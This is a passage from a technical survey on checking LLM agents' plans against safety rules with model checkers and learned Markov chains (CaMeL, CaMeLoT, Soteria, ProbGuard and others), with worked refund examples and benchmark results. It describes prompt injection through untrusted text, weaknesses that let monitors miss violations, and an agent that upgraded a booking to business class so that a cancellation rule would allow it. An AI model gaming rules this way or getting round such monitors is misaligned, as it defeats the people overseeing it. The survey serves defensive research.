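Counterexamples also help when a plan fails its check, because they may show that the error is in the translation rather than the plan. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 34 studies, found that many systems return counterexamples to the language model for repair. But a model that revises its translation until the checks pass may lose the original meaning. On one set of problems, Rosa and colleagues' repair loop raised the share of GPT-4.1 mini's translations that passed all automatic checks from 40% to 42%,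 but the share that matched the reference fell from 67% to 57%.

When a plan passes, there is no counterexample to inspect. The operator can try to produce one by deliberately breaking the plan, for example by moving `get_order` ahead of `find_user`, and running the check again. If the formula is `G (order_read -> auth)`, the broken plan still passes, which shows that the model is faulty. If the rule is stated about the call to `get_order` instead, the broken plan fails at the first step.

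## Checking a generated program before any tool runs

A language model can also write its plan as a program. The checker can read the branches, loops and tool calls directly from the code, so only the policy still has to be translated into a form the checker can use. An interpreter then runs the same program that passed the check.

### Plans in restricted Python

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way. It defends against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email.

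CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request, which the system trusts, and writes a plan in a restricted subset of Python. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The plan calls the quarantined model like a function, for example to extract an address from a message, and the interpreter stores the answer in a variable. Instructions hidden in the message can change the value of that variable, but they cannot add a call to the plan.

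A changed value can still do harm, for example if it is the account that receives a refund. The interpreter therefore records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the arguments and these records, and allows or denies the call. AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks with injected instructions. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was much more secure on AgentDojo than simpler defences such as filtering the available tools, and completed only modestly fewer tasks.

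CaMeL's policy functions check one call at a time, during the run. If the last step of a plan breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks it only after the agent has made all the earlier calls. These functions are also poorly suited to rules that require a later action, such as closing a ticket, because they check only the current call.

Python is also awkward to check. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even the restricted subset keeps dynamic typing, exceptions and reflection (code that inspects or changes itself), and recommends a dedicated language. Exceptions make ordering rules especially hard to check. Almost any tool call can raise one, so each call has a hidden branch to wherever the program handles the error, and a checker that omits these branches does not cover every run.

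### From the program to a transition system

Nikolaou's system, CaMeLoT, adds a check between CaMeL's planning and execution. For example, a three-line plan might read the messages in a chat channel, have the quarantined model extract Bob's email address from them, and send a direct message to that address.

CaMeLoT parses the code and builds a transition system from it. A tool call becomes a state, and a conditional becomes a state with two successors whose paths later merge. A loop becomes a state from which the program can either repeat the body or exit the loop. The transition system omits the conditions of branches and loops, so the checker treats both outcomes as possible every time.

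Each state carries labels for the tool the plan calls there, the tools it has already called on that path, and the provenance of each argument. CaMeLoT ranks provenance in four levels: values written in the plan itself, values from the user, outputs of untrusted tools, and outputs of the quarantined model. A computed value takes the least trusted level among its inputs. If a value's provenance is uncertain until the run, the value counts as tainted. Bob's address came from the quarantined model, so the message's recipient is tainted.

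The model checker nuXmv then checks the CTL policies, one of which is

`AG (call_send_direct_message → recipient_trusted)`

where `AG` means "on every path, always". The plan violates this policy, and nuXmv returns the path that leads to the third line. CaMeLoT describes the violated policy and the path in English and asks the privileged model for a repaired plan, which might take the address from the user's request instead. This repeats until a plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out. The agent makes no tool calls in the meantime, so there is nothing to undo.

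### A shop plan with a branch and a loop

Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund several orders, and the model writes this plan:

```
1  user = find_user(email)
2  if user.found:
3      wait_for_yes(orders[0])
4      for o in orders:
5          get_order(o)
6          refund(o)
7  end
```

Here `orders` holds one or more distinct order numbers from the customer's message. `wait_for_yes` returns only after the customer has agreed to the given order's refund.

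We check the authentication rule and the confirmation rule together. The authentication automaton again has the states N ("not authenticated"), A ("authenticated") and V ("violation"). The confirmation automaton tracks the order the loop is currently handling. It is in state U if the customer has not confirmed that order, in C if the customer has, and in V once the agent has refunded an order without confirmation. Unless it is in V, it returns to U when the loop moves to another order.

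Each combined state lists the last line completed and the states of the two automata.

| From | Event | To |
|---|---|---|
| (0, N, U) | `find_user` returns an account | (1, A, U) |
| (0, N, U) | `find_user` returns an error, and the plan ends | (7, N, U) |
| (1, A, U) | the customer confirms the first order | (3, A, C) |
| (3, A, C) | `get_order` for the first order | (5, A, C) |
| (5, A, C) | `refund` | (6, A, C) |
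| (6, A, C) | no orders are left, and the plan ends | (7, A, C) |
| (6, A, C) | `get_order` for another order | (5, A, U) |
| (5, A, U) | `refund` | (6, A, V) |

The last row is a violation. In the counterexample, the customer returns two orders, confirms the first, and receives refunds for both. The plan asks for confirmation before the loop, and that question covers only one order. The model can repair the plan by removing line 3 and calling `wait_for_yes(o)` inside the loop, just before the refund. In the repaired plan, every further order leads back to combined states that the search has already visited, so seven combined states cover any number of orders.

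The search could instead unroll the loop into a fixed number of passes. One pass would have missed this error, because the customer did confirm the first order. Two passes would find it, but in general no fixed number is enough unless the interpreter also stops the loop after that many passes.

Treating every exit as optional also means the transition system includes a run that never leaves the loop. This doesn't affect checks of safety rules. But if the plan emails the customer after the loop, the property "the customer eventually receives an email" fails on the endless run, even though the list of orders is finite. To avoid this false failure, the checker must assume that loops finish.

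The search follows both outcomes of `find_user` and must connect each one to the condition on line 2. If the transition system omitted that condition, the search would include a run in which the lookup fails but the plan still reads an order, and it would report a violation that cannot occur.

CaMeLoT omits conditions. It also treats tools as black boxes, so its labels record that the plan called `find_user`, not whether the lookup succeeded. It would therefore accept both the repaired plan and a version without line 2, which reads the orders even if the lookup fails.

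### The size of the search

A plan with 40 program points and two three-state rules has at most 40 × 3 × 3 = 360 combined states.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) measured plans written by CaMeL-style agents. Plans averaged 52 lines, 5 tool calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo, and 213 lines, 41 tool calls and 40 branches for operating a desktop computer. If every line is a program point, two three-state rules give a 213-line plan at most 213 × 3 × 3 = 1,917 combined states. Forty branches in a row allow about a trillion paths, but the search does not follow each one separately, because paths that reach the same line with the same rule states share a combined state.

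The facts that a policy refers to enlarge the state space more than the length of the plan does. Each yes-or-no fact, such as whether a certain argument is tainted, can double the number of states. Ten such facts raise the bound from 360 states to 368,640, slightly more than SPIN searched in about a minute for the two garbage robots. Dantas and colleagues warn that the state space grows exponentially with plan length, and say that existing verified systems handle 5 to 30 actions. Their warning applies to program plans if each additional step adds a new fact to track.

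### How CaMeLoT performed

Nikolaou tested how much of CaMeL's checking could move from the run to the planning stage. CaMeLoT could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently open a shared file. Nikolaou then ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeLoT could repair plans only by replacing unsupported Python.

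| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both allowed the plan, and it completed the task | 42 |
| Both allowed the plan, but it did not do what the user wanted | 22 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| The task succeeded only under CaMeLoT | 9 |
| The task succeeded only under CaMeL | 7 |

CaMeLoT alone would have completed 51 tasks, and CaMeL alone 49. An agent that must pass both checks, as Nikolaou intends, would have completed 42. Repair would presumably recover some of the blocked tasks, and a stronger model would write better plans. The test included no attacks on the agent, so it measures how often the two checks agree and how many tasks are lost, but not how well the checks protect against attacks.

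A second experiment used rules that CaMeL was not designed to express. The agent acted as a security analyst who may disconnect a suspicious computer from the network only after confirming which computer is affected, opening a ticket and obtaining approval. Nikolaou wrote one safe plan and seven unsafe variants, one for each rule. CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified CaMeL that tracked only taint caught one. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four unsafe plans in response to requests that encouraged it to cut corners, CaMeLoT caught all of them and the simplified CaMeL caught none. These results confirm that the temporal rules work as designed on a small set of cases built around them.

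Security rules alone would accept a plan that does nothing, so CaMeLoT can also extract requirements from the user's request, such as "the plan must be able to reach the password change after it has checked the transactions". The language model chooses from ten fixed forms, and ordinary code turns its choices into CTL. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified exactly the required actions in 85 of the 97 tasks.

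Nikolaou also had models write the CTL formulas themselves. Only 182 of 655 formulas from GPT-4.1 nano were well-formed and used known names, compared with 493 of 494 from Claude Haiku 4.5, so the fixed forms mainly help weaker models.

### Soteria's contracts

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) replaces Python with a small planning language and gives each tool a contract, with a precondition on the arguments of a call and a postcondition on its result. Soteria can also reason about the result of a call, whereas CaMeLoT records only that the call happened.

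One of their examples is a plan to cancel an airline reservation. It looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, and cancels if no more than 24 hours have passed. Otherwise it stops. The airline's policy also requires checking that the passenger has not flown any part of the trip, but the plan omits this check.

The checker works through the plan step by step. At each step, it keeps a formula, called the symbolic state, that covers every combination of values the plan's variables could have there. To move along a transition, it computes

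`state after = state before, and the branch condition, and the call's postcondition`

For example, it adds "hours ≤ 24" on the path to the cancellation. Where paths meet, it joins their formulas with "or". A single formula can therefore cover infinitely many reservations, which a search that lists states one by one could not.

Soteria uses the symbolic state for three checks, which it passes to Dafny, an automatic program verifier:

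- **Tool contracts.** At every call, the symbolic state must imply the tool's precondition.
- **Progress.** The plan must be able to reach every intermediate step, and at least one branch must be open wherever it has to choose. A plan with branches for "under 24 hours" and "over 24 hours" fails, because it gets stuck at exactly 24.
- **Policy compliance.** The checker keeps a numbered log of the calls, with their arguments and results, and a record of which results each variable depends on. Every rule must hold of this log at every end of the plan, including the ends where the agent gives up.

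Checking the rules only at the ends is enough for safety properties, because a violation stays in the log. In the example, the log contains a cancellation with no earlier check for flown segments, so Dafny reports an error. The language model receives a description of the failed rule and can revise the plan up to eight times. If no version passes every check, Soteria continues with the one that passed the most and warns the agent about the remaining rules.

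The checker rejects plans with loops. The planning language has a `for_each` action for iterating over a list, but the shop plan could not jump back to an earlier step.

Longer plans can reuse sub-plans for standard procedures, such as cancelling or refunding. Soteria checks each sub-plan once and gives it its own contract. A larger plan can then call the sub-plan like a tool, and the checker uses only that contract. With GPT-5.4-mini on airline tasks, 65 of 68 plans passed within the allowed revisions when sub-plans were available, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

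The contract has to include everything that later rules depend on. Suppose the shop limits refunds to $500 per session, and a sub-plan refunds at most $300. The sub-plan stays within the limit, but a plan that invokes it twice can pay out $600. If the contract omits the amount, the check of the larger plan will miss the violation.

### How Soteria performed

In the experiments, the agent could depart from a plan that had passed the check. The language model received the plan as a checklist, which shrank as results arrived, but it could still request any tool. A monitor tested each request against the rules and the actual trace, and blocked violations. Soteria also has a strict mode that permits only the calls the plan allows at the current step.

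The tests covered 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer jobs with files and documents. He and colleagues wrote 98 rules for these tasks with help from a language model. Writing the rules took a few hours per benchmark. They compared Soteria with four alternatives: an agent that had the policy only in its prompt; NeMo Guardrails, in which a language model judges each call; and two rule-based monitors, AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts. Each pair in the table shows the percentage of tasks completed without any violation, first for the best of the four alternatives and then for Soteria.

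| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 / 60.0 | 20.2 / 35.1 | 2.3 / 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 / 62.0 | 38.6 / 45.6 | 2.3 / 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 / 70.0 | 31.6 / 56.1 | 4.7 / 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 / 88.0 | 46.5 / 90.4 | 11.6 / 18.6 |

Soteria had no violations in any of these tests. The alternatives had between 5 and 42 for each model and benchmark, and at best kept 93% of tasks free of violations. Soteria's zero is less informative than it looks because the monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected and added formulas while auditing the results. If a formula misstated the airline's policy, this score would not show it.

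The gains in completed tasks are more informative, but they come from single runs. In a repeat with five runs of GPT-5.4-mini on the airline tasks and only three revisions per plan, Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The Toolathlon results also depend on counting only completions without violations. Including those with violations, Claude Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of the tasks without guardrails, compared with 18.6% under Soteria.

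To find out which part of the system helped, He and colleagues added the parts one at a time on the airline tasks.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked plan | 44% success, 13 violations | 32% success, 27 violations |
| Checked plan | 46%, 10 | 32%, 24 |
| Checked plan with sub-plans | 50%, 12 | 38%, 22 |
| The same with the monitor | 60%, 0 | 62%, 0 |

Checking the plan made little difference without the monitor, because the agent could depart from a correct plan at any time. A proof about a plan covers the run only if the software makes the run follow the plan, as CaMeL's interpreter does. The comparison does not include the monitor without a plan, so it does not show how much the plan adds to the monitor.

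The retail tasks suggest that plans help some models finish. With a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 made the expected change in every task that needed one. Without guardrails, it made the change in only 57% of those tasks, and often handed the customer to a human instead, after looking up everything it needed.

Soteria writes a new plan at every turn of a conversation, which raises the cost. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without guardrails. Toolathlon tasks need only one plan, and their cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43, partly because the agent wasted fewer steps. Planning took a median of 0.4 to 2.7 seconds per turn, depending on the model, which is short enough for a customer to wait.

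### When the agent replaces its plan

In a conversation with several turns, the agent writes several plans, and later ones depend on results that did not exist when it wrote the first. The program under analysis may therefore change while it runs, which Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, identify as one way agents differ from ordinary software.

A series of checks can still cover the whole run if each one starts in the right place. Let q be the state that a rule's automaton has reached after the actual trace so far. When the agent proposes a new plan, the checker searches from the pair (start of the plan, q). The argument then goes as follows:

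1. At the start of the run, q is the automaton's initial state, which is not V.
2. If the search from (start of the plan, q) never reaches V, no path through the plan's transition system leads to a violation.
3. If the real calls and results follow one of these paths, the automaton is not in V at any point while the agent carries out the plan.
4. If the agent abandons the plan halfway, the automaton's state at that moment becomes the new q, which is again not V, and the next check starts from there.

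By induction, the run never violates the rule, however many plans it takes. The argument requires that the agent make only calls the current plan allows and that the transition system include every outcome the tools can produce. With several rules, q is a combination of states. For rules with variables, q also includes stored data, such as the set of confirmed orders.

Starting every check from the initial state instead would reject some safe plans and accept some unsafe ones. A plan that only calls `get_order` is safe once the customer has authenticated, but the check would reject it. If a rule forbids the agent from emailing outsiders after it has read an order, the check would accept a plan that only sends such an email, even if an earlier plan had already read an order.

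As He and colleagues describe it, Soteria's checker starts with an empty log for each plan, so it can make both errors. The monitor uses the full trace and would block the email, but only after the agent has made a plan that depends on sending it.

The argument does not extend to liveness properties such as "every refund is eventually followed by an email". Each plan might satisfy this property by ending with an email to the customer, but if the agent replaces each plan just before the email, the run violates it. Soteria therefore checks such requirements again at the end of the task.

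### Outcomes that the model leaves out

A false contract can make the checker skip an outcome that can actually occur. For example, if the contract for `find_user` states that the tool always returns an account, the checker accepts a plan that ignores errors. The progress check even rejects a plan that handles the error in a separate intermediate step, because no run allowed by the contract can reach that step.

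Soteria's monitor checks each result against the tool's postcondition and aborts the run if the result violates it. This prevents later calls from relying on a false assumption, but it cannot undo what the tool has already done.

A call to `refund` can time out even though the shop's payment went through. In strict mode, Soteria lets the language model retry from the same step after an execution error, which is harmless for a lookup but could pay a refund twice. A safe model of `refund` needs three outcomes (paid, not paid and unknown), and if the outcome is unknown, the plan should look up the payment before retrying.

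### Facts that change during the run

Other people can change the shop's data while the agent works. Barke and Murali give the example of an agent that checks a calendar early in a conversation and books a meeting much later, when the time may no longer be free. The proof that a lookup came before the booking is still correct, because it is only about the order of calls in the trace. But the operator wanted the rule so that the agent would book only free times, and the proof does not guarantee that.

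The checker could follow every step with an outside event that may change any order. No plan could then guarantee that an order is unchanged when the agent refunds it, because the order might change between the last lookup and the payment. Only the `refund` tool can prevent this, by checking the order and paying in a single operation.

An agent can also change the facts that a rule checks. In one of the airline tests without guardrails, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class and then cancelled it, because the policy allows cancellations in business class. Soteria's formula for this rule requires an earlier lookup that showed business class or another valid reason. If the agent looked up the reservation again after the upgrade, the formula would accept the cancellation.

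### Steps that depend on free text

Some branches depend on the meaning of a text. For example, if refunds depend on why the customer is unhappy, the plan can have a model classify the complaint as "faulty", "unwanted" or "other" and branch on the answer. The checker explores all three answers, so the ordering rules hold even if an attacker wrote the complaint. Soteria has a special action for such questions. The plan can state a condition that the answer must meet, and Soteria checks it during the run and halts safely if repeated attempts fail.

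Checking a program before any tool runs works only if the planner can list the possible tool results in advance. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes a coding agent that must run tests and fix the ones that fail. The next step depends on the error message, and each fix changes the next message, so the agent has to read each result and write a new plan.

Hidden instructions in the result can then influence the new plan. The induction still holds, because it does not depend on why the agent wrote a plan. But an attacker may get the agent to write any plan that the rules allow, so the rules must be as strict as they would be for an untrusted agent.

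*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) limits this influence in a system where a central planner assigns subtasks to several agents. When a subtask fails, the only text the planner receives from the agent is a reason chosen from a fixed list. The planner can change only the unfinished subtasks, using a fixed set of repairs. The system checks every revised plan against preset policies that restrict which tools each subtask may use and which agents may receive its output.

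The researchers tested Kaer on their own benchmark with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. With Sol, Kaer blocked 92% of the attacks, compared with 70% for ControlValve, an earlier defence that fixes the permitted order of agents at the start, and 35% for a system without a defence. With Terra, the figures were 88%, 80% and 48%. Kaer also completed more harmless tasks than ControlValve (64% compared with 54% with Sol, and 66% compared with 34% with Terra). Most of the successful attacks used the ordinary outputs of subtasks, which the fixed list does not restrict.

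### How far the guarantee reaches

Dantas and colleagues, whose systematic search ended in May 2026, found no study that guaranteed dynamically assembled plans were safe before execution. They say such checks do not apply to agents that plan as they go, and recommend monitoring during the run instead. CaMeLoT and Soteria, which appeared later that year, show that the checks do apply if the agent writes each plan as a program. Their guarantees cover one plan at a time and depend on the accuracy of the transition system or the contracts. Neither system proves a sequence of plans safe by checking each one from the current rule state, although Soteria's monitor already keeps traces that would supply that state.

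Checking in advance is also more useful when the agent can plan further ahead. A plan for a whole refund lets the checker find a missing confirmation before the first lookup. If the agent has to replan after every result, each plan is a single call, and checking it from the current rule state is the same test that a gate performs just before the call runs.

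## Predicting violations from a model learned from past runs

An agent that replans after every result never writes a plan long enough to search for violations. But if it has run many times before, software can use traces of those runs, which show what the agent tends to do next, to estimate the chance that the current run will end in a violation. This estimate depends on how often the agent has taken each action in the past, whereas a check of a plan or a gate covers everything that the plan or gate permits.

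### From traces to a Markov chain

The model is usually a Markov chain, a transition system in which the probability of each step depends only on the current state. *AgentAssay* (2026) argues that building an explicit model is infeasible for language model agents, because natural language makes the number of states effectively infinite. The usual answer is abstraction, in which software replaces each moment of a run with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions. This leaves a handful of states, and the software estimates the probabilities by counting transitions between them. If past runs were in one state 100 times and moved from there to a violation 4 times, the estimated probability of that transition is 4%.

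A probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, takes the chain and a formula and returns a probability instead of a yes or no. The formula specifies the event, such as a run ever reaching a violation or reaching one within a given number of steps.

### A refund chain with invented numbers

Suppose the shop's agent handles one order per conversation. After it has read the order, the conversation is always in one of four states:

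- `read`: the customer has not confirmed, and no question about it is pending.
- `asked`: the agent has asked the customer to confirm and is waiting for the answer.
- `safe`: the customer has confirmed, or has left without a refund.
- `violation`: the agent has refunded the order without a yes.

The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| From | To `read` | To `asked` | To `safe` | To `violation` |
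|---|---|---|---|---|
| `read` | 0 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| `asked` | 0.25 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.03 |

A run never leaves `safe` or `violation`. It goes from `asked` back to `read` if the customer replies with a question about something else.

Let r be the chance of an eventual violation from `read`, and a the chance from `asked`. Each is the chance of a violation on the next step plus the chance of one later:

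`r = 0.04 + 0.80 × a`
`a = 0.03 + 0.25 × r`

Substituting the second equation into the first gives r = 0.064 + 0.2r, so r = 0.08 and a = 0.05. An agent that has just read the order has an 8% chance of refunding it without confirmation, twice the chance that it does so on the next step.

Suppose a monitor warns whenever the chance of staying safe is below 95%. The chance in `read` is 92%, and every conversation passes through `read`, so every conversation triggers a warning, even though 92% of conversations would stay safe without one. A gate that blocks unconfirmed refunds would stop every violation without using probabilities.

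Prediction is more useful when a gate cannot prevent the violation at the last moment. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Once the agent has left the kitchen, refusing its next action does not keep the ten minutes from running out, so a monitor has to intervene earlier.

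### How ProbGuard builds its chain

For the stove rule, ProbGuard defines each state by whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. A domain expert defines the unsafe states and rules out impossible states and transitions. In the driving version, for example, a car that has crashed cannot later reach its destination.

ProbGuard then estimates each transition probability from the traces, with a correction called Laplace smoothing:

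`P(i → j) = (n_ij + α) / (n_i + k_i × α)`

Here n_ij is the number of observed transitions from state i to state j, n_i is the total number of transitions out of i, and k_i is the number of states that can follow i. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose three states can follow a given state, one of them a violation, and the agent left that state 20 times without going straight to the violation. The observed frequency of the transition to the violation is 0, but the smoothed estimate is 1/23, or 4.3%. Smoothing avoids treating an event as impossible just because it has not happened yet. With so few observations, however, the estimate comes entirely from the added constant.

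The sampling guarantee is of a type called "probably approximately correct" (PAC):

`Pr(|estimated chance − true chance| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ`

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues use an error ε of 0.1 and a confidence parameter δ of 0.05 in their analysis. This means that, with at least 95% probability over the choice of traces, the estimated chance of staying safe is within 10 percentage points of the true chance. For the household agent, this guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces, depending on the chain.

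Wang, Poskitt and colleagues collected 30 traces per task, too few for the guarantee to apply to the chains they tested. They say they wanted to find out whether the warnings are useful with little data. Even with enough traces, an error of 10 percentage points would be too large for the shop, where an estimated risk of 8% could mean a true risk anywhere from 0% to 18%. Reducing the error to one percentage point would take on the order of a hundred times as many traces.

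During a run, ProbGuard identifies the current state and looks up the probability of staying safe from there. If that probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard intervenes, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter. ProbGuard can halt the agent or add an alert to its prompt. The alert includes the rule at risk, the current state and the predicted transition, but the agent may ignore it. With the probabilities computed in advance, the check takes less than 50 milliseconds for chains of up to 32 states.

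### How ProbGuard performed

The household tests used GPT-4o mini on simulated tasks from a benchmark called SafeAgentBench.

| Intervention | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Alert in the prompt, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Halting runs at random would reduce unsafe outcomes and completed tasks by the same proportion. At θ = 0.5, halting reduced unsafe outcomes by 47% and completed tasks by 31%, so the predictions were informative but not very selective. The alert did better, reducing them by 65% and 20%.

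It is unclear how much of that improvement came from the prediction. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents deliberately corrupted predictions, and some of the safety gains remained. An alert that reminds the agent of a safety rule may help even when the predicted probability is wrong. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues did not test random alerts, which would have separated the effect of the reminder from that of the prediction. Dantas and colleagues cite the 65% reduction as the result of a single household study, and give most of the field's main claims their lowest certainty rating.

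The second domain was Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. ProbGuard warned before the violation in all seven scenarios. At θ = 0.3, it warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms on safe runs. The false alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7, the setting that gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds.

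REDriver, an earlier monitor that measures how close quantities such as speed and distance are to breaking a rule, mostly gave less advance warning than ProbGuard. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues do not report REDriver's false alarm rate, so the comparison is hard to interpret. They also compare ProbGuard with AgentSpec, the rule-based monitor, but the only figure they give is that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens.

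### AgentGuard and Markov decision processes

ProbGuard learns its chain before deployment and does not update it. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a monitor that keeps learning while the agent works. Its model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the outcome. For example, if the agent chooses to run a test suite, the model gives the probabilities that the tests pass, fail or time out.

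The developer defines the states by hand. AgentGuard updates the transition frequencies after each action, and Storm periodically checks the updated model. Koohestani applies AgentGuard to RepairAgent, an agent that fixes bugs. Storm can compute the probability that the agent eventually fixes the bug, or the expected number of cycles until it finishes. A very high number of cycles suggests a loop. AgentGuard is a proof of concept, and Koohestani reports no measurements of its accuracy or its effect on safety.

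The probability of a violation in a decision process depends on how the agent chooses, so the checker returns the highest and lowest probabilities over all ways of choosing. In the shop, an agent in `read` can choose `refund`, which leads straight to `violation`. Once the log contains one such refund, the highest probability is 100%. The lowest is 0%, because the agent could always wait for a yes. This range is close to the uninformative result for an agent that may call any tool, because the calculation does not include how often the agent makes each choice. A decision process is more useful when the result depends on something the agent does not choose, such as whether the tests pass.

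*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the hand-written states with a decision tree built from the yes-or-no questions that best predict the next tool call. Unlike ProbGuard, TriCEGAR doesn't smooth its estimates, so a transition missing from the log gets a probability of zero. In a demonstration on file operations, it detected runs with unusual proportions of reading and writing, but also raised many false alarms. Koohestani and colleagues attribute these to states that cover too many different patterns, and leave the method for splitting such states to later work.

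### When the state omits relevant history

The chain for the shop treats every visit to `read` alike. Suppose the agent becomes more careless after a customer has dodged its question, refunding without a yes on 2% of first visits to `read` and 12% of later ones. If it still asks for confirmation 80% of the time on every visit, one visit in five is a later one, and the average rate of refunding without a yes is 4%, as in the table.

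The chain's estimate of 8% is still correct for a conversation that has just begun. The true risk rises to 18% once the customer has dodged the question, but the chain still gives 8%. With θ = 0.9, the monitor would give no warning when one is most justified. More traces would not fix this, because the PAC guarantee covers sampling error but not a poor choice of states. Adding a state for "asked before" would fix it, but that state needs enough traces of its own.

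An operator can test whether a Markov chain models an agent's traces well enough. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits a chain to half of the traces and compares its predictions with the other half. It also tests whether adding the previous state improves the fit enough to justify a larger model. The chains matched the held-out traces in all seven test systems, but these were controlled simulations.

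The assumption that an agent's next risk level depends only on its current one failed on traces from a real language model. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) collected 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet across 40 simulated tasks and sorted each step into one of five risk levels. A Markov chain that used only the current level predicted the next one correctly 75.3% of the time, compared with 81.6% when it also used the previous level. A statistical test also rejected the assumption.

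### Rare events and changed conditions

If 30 runs contain no violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as 9.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a violation. A learned chain is least reliable for predicting the worst violations, because they are usually rare.

The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks in the traces. When Dhodapkar and Pishori pooled all their tasks, an agent at the "mild" risk level had a 46% chance of a violation within five steps, while an agent at the more serious "critical" level had only a 30% chance. This happened because mild states occurred mostly in communication tasks, all of which ended in violations. When they used a separate chain for each type of task, the risk from "mild" was 85% in communication and below 5% in system administration.

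Their monitor, which used these separate chains, detected 94.7% of the violating test runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones. But the type of task may explain nearly all of this performance. By their counts, a rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, whatever the agent did, would have caught 180 of the 186 violations in the full dataset (97%) and flagged 20 of the 171 safe runs (12%).

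They also conclude that every agent eventually violates safety if it runs unsupervised. This follows from the design of their chain, which has no state for a finished task. The shop chain has such a state, `safe`, and 92% of its runs end there.

A new version of the language model can change every probability at once. Updating the estimates during operation corrects them only slowly if old and new runs count equally. Suppose the log contains 1,000 visits to `read` with 40 unconfirmed refunds, and a new version makes such refunds on 20% of visits. After 100 more visits, the pooled estimate has risen only from 4% to 5.5%.

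Attacks are harder to predict because past frequencies do not limit what an attacker can do. If one message reliably gets the agent to issue a refund without confirmation, the attacker will send that message every time, and the 4% from ordinary conversations will not reflect the risk.

Other predictors work without a fixed set of states. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) proposes sampling possible continuations of the current run and counting how many contain a violation. This method uses the run's whole history, but it requires extra model calls and a simulation of the tools and the customer. Zhao and colleagues asked language models to predict the risk directly. The predictions were much less reliable for later steps, and an agent with a gate based on them used about six times as many tokens on digital tasks as an agent without predictions.

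Some probabilistic guarantees do not require a model of the agent. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) starts from the error rates of the detectors that a policy relies on, such as one that finds personal data. Suppose a leak occurs only if two detectors both miss it, and each misses 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.25%, but if both fail on the same texts, it is 5%. The paper computes an upper bound, 5% in this example, that holds however the errors are correlated. The bound depends on the error rates being right, and an attacker can raise those rates by writing text that fools the detectors.

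### Checking a language model's own probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A checker can use these probabilities directly instead of estimating frequencies from traces. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) build a tree of possible continuations of a short prompt. At each step, they add the most likely tokens until they reach a set share of the probability or a maximum number of tokens, and group the rest into a single end state. Storm then computes exact probabilities for the tree, such as the chance that the text favours male terms. For five tokens from Mistral-7B, that chance was 3.65%, and the calculation covered about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours. The 3.65% is a lower limit, because the tree had to keep only 80% of the probability at each step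 and so could omit two-thirds of the total after five steps. The method gives exact statements about very short outputs, but a single tool call can be longer than five tokens, and what the model writes next depends on the tool's result.

*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) checks whole sequences of decisions in small simulated worlds, such as a frozen lake of 16 squares. The rules of each world are known, the prompt describes only the current state, and a fixed random seed makes the model give the same answer to the same prompt. The checker can therefore query the model in every reachable state and compute the exact probability of an accident. An agent that serves a shop's customers doesn't meet these conditions, because its prompt contains the whole conversation and nobody has an exact model of the customers.

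## Checking each tool call before it runs

A gate tests a tool call when the model requests it. It appends the proposed call to the trace so far, evaluates the rules on the longer trace, and then runs or refuses the call. The agent doesn't have to write a plan, and the operator doesn't have to model how the agent or its tools might behave.

### The gating algorithm

```
trace := empty
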